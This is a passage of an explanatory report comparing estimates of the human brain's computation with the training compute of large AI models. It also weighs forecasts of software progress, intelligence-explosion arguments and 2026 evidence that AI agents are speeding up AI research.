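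The method Carlsmith relies on most counts the signals between nerve cells. A neuron fires by sending out an electrical pulse, or spike, which reaches other neurons through synapses. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith assumes that a neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second on average:

(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) = 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals per second

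In a simple model, each spike that arrives at a synapse adds a number to the receiving neuron's input, which takes about one FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case synapses do something more complicated, so the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Working out when each of the 10^11 neurons fires takes another 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The top of that range is roughly enough to run the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe a neuron's voltage in detail that many neuroscientists would consider unnecessary here. Carlsmith thinks learning probably fits within the same range. The brain also signals in other ways, such as with slower chemical signals, but these are generally less precise or less common than spikes.

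The inputs could easily be wrong. Several older estimates assumed about 100 spikes a second, which would raise the number of spike arrivals at least a hundredfold. One research group needed a deep neural network to imitate a single neuron accurately, and modelling a whole brain that way could take 10^21 FLOP/s. But many neurons may do redundant work, and the same counting method can overestimate the capacity of computer chips. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers more convincing.

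### Checks from vision, energy and communication

Another method estimates the compute needed to match a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, then scales up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that detecting edges and motion, as the retina does, takes 10^9 calculations a second. The whole brain is 10^3 to 10^6 times as large as the retina, depending on whether the comparison uses mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. But the retina does more than detect edges and motion, and neural networks that predict its output signals use 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s.

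The visual cortex gives a similar comparison. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, uses about 10^9 FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that rate would take 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's middle guesses, which he calls "very made-up", are that fully human-level recognition would take 100 times as much compute and that such recognition uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity. Since the visual cortex has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, these guesses imply 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

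The brain runs on about 20 watts, which by Landauer's principle allows it to erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. That corresponds to 10^19 FLOP/s if each operation erases as many bits as in current digital multipliers. This isn't a strict limit on the FLOP/s a computer would need to match the brain, because the brain may not work by operations that erase bits. Still, many of the experts thought the requirement was far lower than 10^19 FLOP/s.

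The last method compares how fast brains and computers move information. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, thought the brain's communication capacity was no better than that of a V100, a 2017 graphics chip that performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. AI Impacts, a research group, estimated how many connections the brain's signals cross each second and compared this rate with that of supercomputers.

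| Method | FLOP/s for a whole brain |
|---|---|
| Synapses, spikes and neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Retina, edges and motion only | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Retina, neural-network models | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Visual cortex, middle guesses | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| Energy limit | Below about 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication, compared with a V100 | 10^14 or less |
| Communication, compared with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

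Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain's task performance, and puts the probability that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed below 10%. The methods behind these estimates share some assumptions about how the brain works, so the overlap in their results is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent.

### From a rate to a lifetime

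A person has lived about 10^9 seconds by age 32. Multiplying by Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s gives 10^24 FLOP. Ajeya Cotra used this lifetime figure in a 2020 study of AI training compute, and Forethought uses it too. Stopping at age 18 would give 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a small change compared with the uncertainty in the rate. Carlsmith's estimate includes the computation for learning, so it makes sense to apply it to the years in which a person learns.

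The total covers everything a brain does, including sleeping, walking and recognising faces. If only a tenth of the brain deals with the kind of material a language model learns, the figure to compare with pretraining is about 10^23.

### The gap with the largest training runs

Forethought assumed in March 2025 that GPT-6 would train with 10^29 FLOP, 100,000 times the lifetime figure for the human brain. This extends an earlier pattern in which each GPT model before GPT-5 was roughly a hundred times as large as the one before, according to the news site Transformer. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so two more hundredfold increases would give about 10^29.

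GPT-5 broke the pattern by using less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI was getting better returns from post-training but could not yet scale it to GPT-4.5's level of compute.

GPT-6 Astra was out by mid-September 2026, when Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported its benchmark scores. OpenAI has not disclosed its training compute, but data-centre capacity makes 10^29 FLOP very unlikely. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month* (Lee, 2025) estimated the capacity of the largest site at the end of 2025, using 16-bit arithmetic. A run of 10^29 FLOP equals 5,000 GPT-4 runs and would have taken that site about 20 years. Even if narrower number formats and several linked sites had made training ten times as fast, it would have taken two years. Epoch AI thinks that runs longer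 than nine months don't make economic sense, and in nine months that one site could have delivered about 4 × 10^27 FLOP.

The largest training run Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A less certain forum estimate, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, puts the largest pretraining run of 2026, possibly that of Anthropic's Mythos 5, at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. These estimates are 500 and 1,300 times the lifetime figure, so the gap is about three orders of magnitude instead of five. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level in mid-2025, they will reach 10^29 FLOP in late 2028.

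Carlsmith's range is so wide that the size of the gap depends mostly on the brain estimate. Each entry in the last three columns is a run's training compute divided by a brain's lifetime compute. The table includes DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, at 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, as an example of a capable model that used much less compute than the largest ones.

| Brain FLOP/s | Lifetime FLOP | V4.1-Flash | Grok 4 | Largest 2026 run (forum estimate) |
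|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 430 | 50,000 | 130,000 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 4.3 | 500 | 1,300 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 0.04 | 5 | 13 |
| 10^18 | 10^27 | 0.004 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 0.000004 | 0.0005 | 0.0013 |

The brain would use as much compute as the largest runs only if it needed around 10^18 FLOP/s, ten times the top of Carlsmith's main range. For V4.1-Flash, the break-even point is 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, well inside that range. If the brain needs more than that, it uses more compute than the V4.1-Flash run did. It is therefore quite possible that a current model has learned more facts than any person with less computation than a person's brain performs.

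A compute multiplier compares two learners with the same abilities, so none of these ratios is one. Forethought explicitly makes the necessary assumption that each of the model's operations is as useful as one of the brain's. Grok 4 has more knowledge than any adult but still can't do everything an adult can. Much of its training compute also went into reinforcement learning, which adds few facts.

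### More computation per word

People learn from far fewer words than language models do, but their brains perform much more computation per word. Dividing the lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP by the 200 million words a person hears or reads gives about 5 × 10^15 FLOP per word. V4.1-Flash has 16 billion active parameters and uses 6 × 16 × 10^9 ≈ 10^11 FLOP per training token. The brain therefore uses about 50,000 times as much computation per word as the model uses per token, although the two totals differ only by a factor of about four.

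Even with a brain estimate of 10^13 FLOP/s, the person would use 500 times as much computation per word. Some of that computation goes into seeing and moving, but people can also think about a sentence long after hearing it. The comparison suggests that a learner could make up for having little text by doing more computation on each piece. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems would have to do the same.

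### Byrnes's case for a single graphics card

Steven Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that 10^14 FLOP/s is a conservative upper bound for an AI system as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. Byrnes bases this on the low end of Carlsmith's ranges for synapse count and firing rate, and assumes one FLOP per arriving spike. An RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, is about that fast, at 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Byrnes gives a 75% probability that one such card could run the system at human speed, once researchers have known the right algorithm for a few years.

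Byrnes expects the true requirement to be lower still, perhaps by a factor of 100, because a program could carry out the brain's algorithm without simulating neurons. Emulators for the Super Nintendo, whose processor ran at about 3 megahertz, illustrate the difference. One that reproduced the console perfectly needed a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster, but less exact emulators ran the same games on 25-megahertz machines. The factor of 100 for the brain is a guess, and Byrnes says he offers no justification for it.

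Memory is a weaker part of the argument. Byrnes first estimated that an adult stores at most 10 gigabytes, which the 16-gigabyte graphics card he assumed could hold and read through 100 times a second. He raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader pointed to Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. Byrnes did not change his probabilities, but a person's knowledge fits on the card only if it is well below the new limit.

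Graphics cards may also be poorly suited to the brain's kind of computation. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objects that a 4090 reaches its top speed only on dense matrix multiplication, while few of the brain's synapses are active at any moment. The card can read about 10^12 bytes a second from memory. If it had to fetch a one-byte parameter for each arriving spike, it could handle 10^12 arrivals a second, a tenth to a hundredth of Byrnes's count. Byrnes would answer that a good program wouldn't work synapse by synapse, so his argument depends heavily on an algorithm that nobody has found yet.

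In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that one gaming card could be enough even to train the system from scratch. He had pointed out earlier that raising a 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times as much brain computation as a year of the engineer's work. The corresponding ratio for language models may be several hundred million. At 10^14 FLOP/s, 20 years of brain computation comes to 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about the training compute of EngGPT2 and 1/8,000 of Grok 4's. One card would need more than 20 years to perform that many operations, or about three months if the hundredfold reduction is real.

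Byrnes also compares GPT-3 with the brain directly. He supposes that a thought takes 0.3 seconds and uses a tenth of a brain that runs at 10^14 FLOP/s, or 3 × 10^12 FLOP. He estimates that a forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes 3 × 10^11 FLOP, a tenth as much compute per "thought". But by the 6ND rule, the two passes take about 10^12 FLOP per token, which reduces the difference to a factor of about three. Byrnes also treats one token as one thought, so his comparison is weak evidence about whether GPT-3 or the brain learns more per operation.

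### Saving data by spending compute

In a 2026 LessWrong essay, Samuel Knoche argues that most of the apparent gap in sample efficiency comes from unfair comparisons, and that closing the rest will take more computation. Knoche expects progress to come from systems that learn a model of their surroundings, then practise and plan inside it. Dreamer 4, a 2025 system, learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft this way, using only recorded gameplay. This approach takes more computation because the computer simulates many hours of experience for each hour of real experience.

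This fits the limited-text experiments, where ensembles and repeated passes reduced the amount of text needed but used far more compute. It also fits the large amount of computation that people seem to do for each word. Knoche doubts that anyone could train a human-level system with less than a thousand times the compute budget of the best consumer card, though he allows that he may lack the imagination to think of a more efficient algorithm.

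Knoche gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of the game-playing program EfficientZero V2 could match a human driver after about two years of varied driving experience. This version would need over a thousand times as much memory as Tesla's current cars have. Byrnes has replied that he bases his own low estimate mainly on how much computation the brain does and only slightly on sample efficiency. The two therefore disagree most about whether the brain's algorithm would run efficiently on a chip.

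Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes another form of the same trade, using very large networks. They would have more than 10 trillion parameters, possibly more than 100 trillion, and would train on only about 100 million words of varied text. Training would take relatively few steps, and the step size would repeatedly rise and fall.

The idea comes partly from "grokking", an effect researchers first saw in small networks learning arithmetic. Such a network first memorises its examples and fails on new ones. Much later in training, it sometimes finds the general rule and starts solving new problems correctly. Gwern suspects that ordinary training leaves language models stuck in the memorising stage. Large steps would push a network away from solutions that depend on memorised details, and the enormous number of parameters would give it a path to a more general solution.

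The proposal needs little compute. One hundred million words are about 130 million tokens, so by the 6ND rule, one pass takes about 8 × 10^21 FLOP with 10 trillion parameters and 8 × 10^22 with 100 trillion. A lifetime budget of 10^24 FLOP would cover about 130 passes with the smaller network or 13 with the larger. Storing and updating that many parameters is a harder engineering problem than supplying the compute.

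Such a network would memorise little, so Gwern suggests shrinking it after training and then teaching it facts from a larger collection of text. The proposal would help with acquiring broad knowledge only if a network that generalises well also learns new facts from fewer mentions.

### What evidence would separate the three views

A good first test would be to train many networks on the same 100 million words. The Slowrun record used about 10^21 FLOP on that amount of text, a thousandth of the lifetime figure. At EngGPT2's price, a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about €9 million, which a large laboratory can afford. If loss and test scores improved steadily up to 10^24 FLOP with replay, simulation and rewritten text, the result would support Knoche's view. If they levelled off far below human performance, that would suggest that adding computation to known methods is not the solution.

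Gwern's idea leads to the more specific prediction that, at equal compute, a huge network trained with large, cycling steps should eventually beat a smaller one on problems that require a general rule, even if it does worse on average. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes testing this with little compute on arithmetic, by selecting the hardest 0.1% of problems and checking whether scores on them improve faster as training grows. A better score at one size wouldn't be enough, because the prediction is about the rate of improvement.

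Byrnes's view depends on a method that cuts both text and compute by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has published one. The warm-up on cellular automata cut both by a factor of only about 1.5. The lack of a published method is only weak evidence against Byrnes, because he expects a small group to find it rather suddenly. Neuroscience could test his estimate sooner. If simple models of neurons could replace real ones in a working circuit, the low end of Carlsmith's range would become more likely, whereas a single graphics card would seem far too weak if the models had to be complicated.

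### Energy

At 20 watts for 10^9 seconds, a brain uses 2 × 10^10 joules, or about 5,600 kilowatt-hours. Training Apertus 70B took 5 gigawatt-hours, roughly 900 times as much. This ratio is the product of two others:

energy ratio = (FLOP for training ÷ FLOP in a lifetime) × (brain FLOP per joule ÷ accelerator FLOP per joule)

If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, it achieves 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. Apertus's training averaged 3.7 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, so the brain is about 130 times as efficient per operation, and the model used about seven times as many operations as the brain. Both ratios depend on the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s, but their product, which is the ratio of energy used, does not.

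| Brain FLOP/s | Operations, Apertus ÷ brain | Efficiency, brain ÷ accelerators | Energy, Apertus ÷ brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 670 | 1.3 | 900 |
| 10^15 | 6.7 | 130 | 900 |
| 10^17 | 0.067 | 13,000 | 900 |

If the low estimates of the brain's compute are right, accelerators are already almost as efficient per operation as the brain, and nearly all of the extra energy Apertus used comes from using more operations. Better algorithms would then be the main way to save energy. If the high estimates are right, Apertus used fewer operations than a brain does, and the whole difference in energy comes from hardware. Measuring the brain's energy use more accurately would not settle which estimate is right.

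Part of the hardware difference arises because chips run below their peak rate. At the peak rate Forethought uses for current chips, which assumes low-precision numbers, the brain is only about five times as efficient on the central estimate. The estimated efficiency limit for ordinary transistors doing 16-bit arithmetic is about six times the central estimate for the brain. Chips built from ordinary transistors could therefore become more efficient than the brain, unless the brain's true rate of computation is near the top of Carlsmith's range.

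For the largest models, the number of operations contributes more to the energy gap than the energy per operation. If Grok 4's training was as energy-efficient as Apertus's, it took about 370 gigawatt-hours, as much as some 67,000 brains use over 32 years. It used 500 times as many operations as one brain performs in that time, at 130 times the energy per operation. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because a brain needs a body, and a whole person at rest uses about 100 watts.

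## Forecasts of how much each source of progress can still deliver

At recent rates, cheaper chips alone would make a model of fixed capability a thousand times cheaper to train in about 17 years. Better software alone would do the same in 3 to 15 years, depending on which estimate of its pace is right. Forecasters disagree about how long software can keep improving, whether it can do so without larger training runs, and how much AI systems will speed up the research.

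### A thousandfold fall in cost

If the cost falls by a factor of g every year, it takes 3/log₁₀ g years to fall a thousandfold. The table applies this formula to Epoch AI's trend for chips and to three estimates for software: the 2026 experiment with old and new datasets and recipes, Ho and colleagues' study of published models, and Ho's later overall guess.

| Source of progress | Annual factor | Years, alone | Years, with cheaper chips |
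|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | 1.49 | 17 | |
| Software, retraining experiment | 1.57 | 15 | 8 |
| Software, published models | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Software, overall guess | 10 | 3 | 3 |

Only the gains in the software rows reduce the gap in FLOP between models and people. A training run of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the central estimate for a human brain by age 32, would cost about €9 billion at EngGPT2's price. Seventeen years of progress in chips would cut that to €9 million, but the run would still take 10^27 FLOP. A thousandfold improvement in software would cut the cost by the same amount and also close the gap.

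Any of these rates could slow. Chip designers have used up most of the gains from narrower number formats, and the energy efficiency of ordinary transistors can improve only an estimated 150- to 300-fold more. The factor of 1.57 comes mostly from better collection and filtering of web pages, and developers can't repeat the gain from removing a bad page. The factor of 3 covers a period that included the switch to transformers. The factor of 10 includes post-training, for which Epoch AI cites a roughly tenfold gain from early reasoning models on science and mathematics tests. That gain came in a single step, and Ho is unsure how fast software improved before it.

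### Forethought's twelve orders of magnitude

Forethought estimates that software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude before it reaches physical limits. Reaching them would take 12 years if software improved by a factor of 10 each year, 25 years at a factor of 3, and about 61 years at a factor of 1.57.

The estimate totals 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12. The first 5 would bring AI training level with human learning, and another 4 to 10 would take it beyond.

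The gap of five orders of magnitude assumes 10^29 FLOP for GPT-6. Using the largest runs instead, at around 10^27 FLOP, reduces the gap to three orders and the total to between 7 and 13. But the relevant figure is the compute current methods would need to match a person, which could well be more than 10^27 FLOP, since the largest models still can't do everything a person can.

Matching the efficiency of human learning may cut the compute needed to acquire broad knowledge by less than a factor of ten, since V4.1-Flash used only about four times the central estimate of human lifetime compute.

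AI may be able to surpass human learning because people are far from ideal learners. Forethought points out that people spend little of their time on focused study, that they could learn from much better data, and that the brain is "severely undertrained", meaning it is too large for the amount of data it learns from. Evolution was also limited to building brains from living tissue through blind search, and people can share what they know only through language.

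Some of these gains can be checked roughly. A pupil who has six hours of lessons a day, 180 days a year, for 13 years spends about 14,000 hours in class, or 13% of their waking hours up to age 18. Using every waking hour as well as class time would speed up learning less than eightfold.

In theory, undertraining could account for much more. Under the Chinchilla formula, a compute-optimal network could match a vast one trained on 200 million words by training on about seven times as many. At 20 tokens per parameter, this would take about 10^18 FLOP, a million times less than the brain. But the nanochat model used more than 40 times that much compute and is still far less capable than an adult. The brain evidently doesn't follow this formula, and its heavy computation on each word may be why it needs so few. If so, a smaller brain trained on more data would lose part of what makes people good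 learners, and the saving could be much less than six orders of magnitude.

The range of 4 to 10 comes from Davidson and Houlden's 2025 study and is mostly informed guesswork. In a comment on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one author explains that the estimates came from interviewing people about possible improvements beyond the brain, asking how large they guessed the gains would be, and having others review the results. The author calls the estimates "especially speculative" and accepts that the true uncertainty is wider than the study's simulations allowed.

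The number of facts a network must learn also limits how far compute can fall. A reduction of 12 orders of magnitude from 10^29 FLOP would leave 10^17. That would be enough for only about 33 million 8-bit facts like those in the earlier example, even if the network learned every fact from one mention and filled its parameters completely. A billion facts would take about 900 times as much compute. A network that used only a small fraction of its parameters for each token could do better, but 12 orders of magnitude of headroom is more plausible for reasoning than for broad factual knowledge.

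### How Cotra's assumption fared

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast used comparisons with biology, including the lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP, to estimate how much compute it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy. It then accounted for falling chip prices, rising budgets and better algorithms to estimate when someone could afford that much compute. The median estimate was around 2050.

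Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the compute needed every two to three years, a factor of about 1.3 to 1.4 a year. Hernandez and Brown had measured a halving every 16 months for image recognition, but Cotra chose a slower rate partly because researchers can tune their methods to a benchmark, which makes progress look faster than it is.

Cotra's assumption implies a four- to eightfold saving over the six years since then. A factor of 1.57 a year gives a 15-fold saving, a factor of 3 gives about 700-fold, and a factor of 10 gives a millionfold. The assumption was too low on all three estimates, but by only two- to fourfold on the lowest. Epoch AI's estimate of a factor of 2 to 5 a year, from a knowledge test, suggests that the assumption was also too low for knowledge.

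The blogger Scott Alexander, whose analysis Epoch AI cites, argues that the mistake may have made the forecast date more than a decade too late. By February 2026, Cotra's own estimate had probably moved to the 2030s.

### Whether software can advance without more compute

Training compute can't keep growing fivefold a year indefinitely, so it matters whether software would keep improving without that growth. This question is central to the debate about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software and become better researchers as a result, so progress accelerates even with a fixed stock of chips.

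Economic models of this process use a number r, the returns to research. Doubling all the research effort to date multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many of them. Cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for efficiency to double again, while the effort put in each month has already doubled. Each doubling therefore takes

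2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. With r = 2, each takes 0.71 times as long and progress accelerates. With r = 1 the pace is constant, and with r = 0.5 every doubling takes twice as long as the last.

Published estimates of r fall both above and below 1. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho describes two errors in them that work in opposite directions. Many assume software improves threefold a year. If it actually improves tenfold, the same research effort has produced about twice as much progress on a logarithmic scale, so r should be about twice as high. But the estimates also attribute to research some gains from scale-dependent improvements that occurred only because training runs grew. Replacing the 7-month doubling time with Forethought's 13-month figure for fixed compute would roughly halve r, so the two corrections could cancel out.

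Developers' experience also supports the idea of a bottleneck. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Researchers need large experiments to find out which ones. Other methods hardly work in small models. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model has to succeed at some attempts before there is anything to reward, so using it to train GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time.

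The best evidence against a strict bottleneck is that software has improved a lot at fixed compute, with a thirtyfold saving in the nanoGPT speedrun and a twelvefold saving from newer datasets. These cases don't rule out a bottleneck, because the speedrun's contestants could borrow ideas that others had developed with far more compute. But they suggest that fixing the size of training runs would slow software progress rather than stop it.

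Scale dependence could be a reason to expect more progress. Forethought argues that larger runs make new methods more valuable and easier to notice. If nobody had discovered the transformer, a badly built one in 2026 might still beat an LSTM a hundredfold, and most researchers would notice. If developers increased their runs to 10^32 FLOP and then stopped scaling, they might still have many such methods to find. Nobody knows how many there are, so past rates are a poor guide to future progress, which could be faster or slower.

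### Whether data would be the bottleneck

Current models need enormous amounts of data to learn each new skill, and nobody has collected that much for most jobs. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson argues that nobody will need to, because automated researchers would first look for an algorithm that learns from as few examples as a person does. Companies would then apply it to the rest of the economy. A thousand people in one job could produce about 300 years of experience by recording their work for four months.

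Davidson expects such an algorithm to work outside the tasks on which it was developed. AlphaZero learned chess and Go with the same algorithm, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. The transformer, designed for text, also works for images and sound. The search for such an algorithm wouldn't need ever more data, because researchers can reuse the same text in every experiment.

In his view, data would still slow progress in two ways. First, developers have improved training data mainly by filtering out poor text and paying experts for good examples, but once AI systems are better than the experts, they will have to produce better examples themselves, which takes more thought and compute. Second, today's models understand the transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs, not from the original paper. A newly invented method would have no such literature, so a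 system that learns slowly from small amounts of text might be worse at using its own discoveries than at using older human ones.

Both problems would recur at each stage of progress. Davidson concludes that each step might take 50% longer but could still be shorter than the one before. He would be surprised if data made the whole process take more than twice as long. He concedes that scale-dependent improvements could block the process altogether, but he counts that as a shortage of compute.

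The weakest point is the sample-efficient algorithm. Davidson admits that it's unclear how much the sample efficiency of language models has improved, and he isn't sure that training from scratch will ever be as sample-efficient as people are. He gives other routes, such as learning from material in the conversation and having models write their own practice data. The human brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but perhaps only with a lot of computation per word, and the experiments with limited text also used more computation to learn from less data. If this extra computation is unavoidable, a sample-efficient algorithm would increase the demand for compute when compute is assumed to hardly grow.

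AI systems would still need collected text to acquire broad knowledge, because an automated researcher can't deduce isolated facts, even though it can write a thousand exercises about a new programming language.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up research

By late 2026 these arguments were no longer purely theoretical, because AI systems were doing part of the research. To measure this, some companies and outside evaluators counted the work that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer) were doing, while others looked at how fast new models improved.

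OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) mostly reports the amount of work done. By mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record that month, but OpenAI's supply of compute had also grown, so the agents may not be the only cause. The company names compute as one of the limits on progress and expects overall progress to lag behind these figures.

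In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report added success rates. Agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run but only 25% of requests to write code for running finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) points out that some of the rise may reflect a change in which tasks researchers hand over. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute.

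Finding new algorithms still depended largely on people. According to Infobae, OpenAI's pretraining researchers said people had come up with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. They said they had developed some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one researcher credited Codex with key insights.

OpenAI's models have improved only slightly faster than the general trend. The Russian news site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that they gained 16.4 points a year from August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's own figure for leading models since late 2024 is 14 points a year.

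METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* found a much larger acceleration, after evaluators spent about 11 weeks with the company's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

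A rough estimate of the software gain this could imply assumes that the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and that training compute had been growing fivefold a year and software efficiency threefold, so effective compute was growing 15-fold. At 1.9 times that rate on a logarithmic scale, effective compute would grow about 170-fold a year. If training compute still grew fivefold, software efficiency would have to grow about 34-fold, with a range of 12-fold to 390-fold across the interval. However, KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR's finding applies to "well specified tasks". Reinforcement learning is also easiest on these tasks because they can be checked automatically, so a 34-fold gain would be weak evidence of how fast models are getting better at learning facts.

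Staff at Anthropic estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, far more than the twofold acceleration in results. They may be overestimating, or other parts of the work, such as waiting for experiments to finish, may limit the gains. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would prevent further progress, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion, so outsiders can't check it.

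In one of Anthropic's own tests, which is closer to algorithm research, the company asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and the unreleased Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *anthropic says claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged*. However, the speedup may come from using the chip better rather than performing fewer operations, and the code for a laboratory's main training runs doesn't usually have that much room for improvement.

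Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also attributes the company's faster recent progress to AI systems that help develop their successors. His comments, reported in Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, are an executive's explanation and don't separate the effect of these systems from that of Google's spending on research and chips.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its timelines in November after METR's report. It now thinks AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. This update relies mainly on the evidence from Anthropic, so it isn't independent evidence that research is speeding up. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of full automation of AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns that small changes in the assumed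 acceleration can shift such dates a lot.
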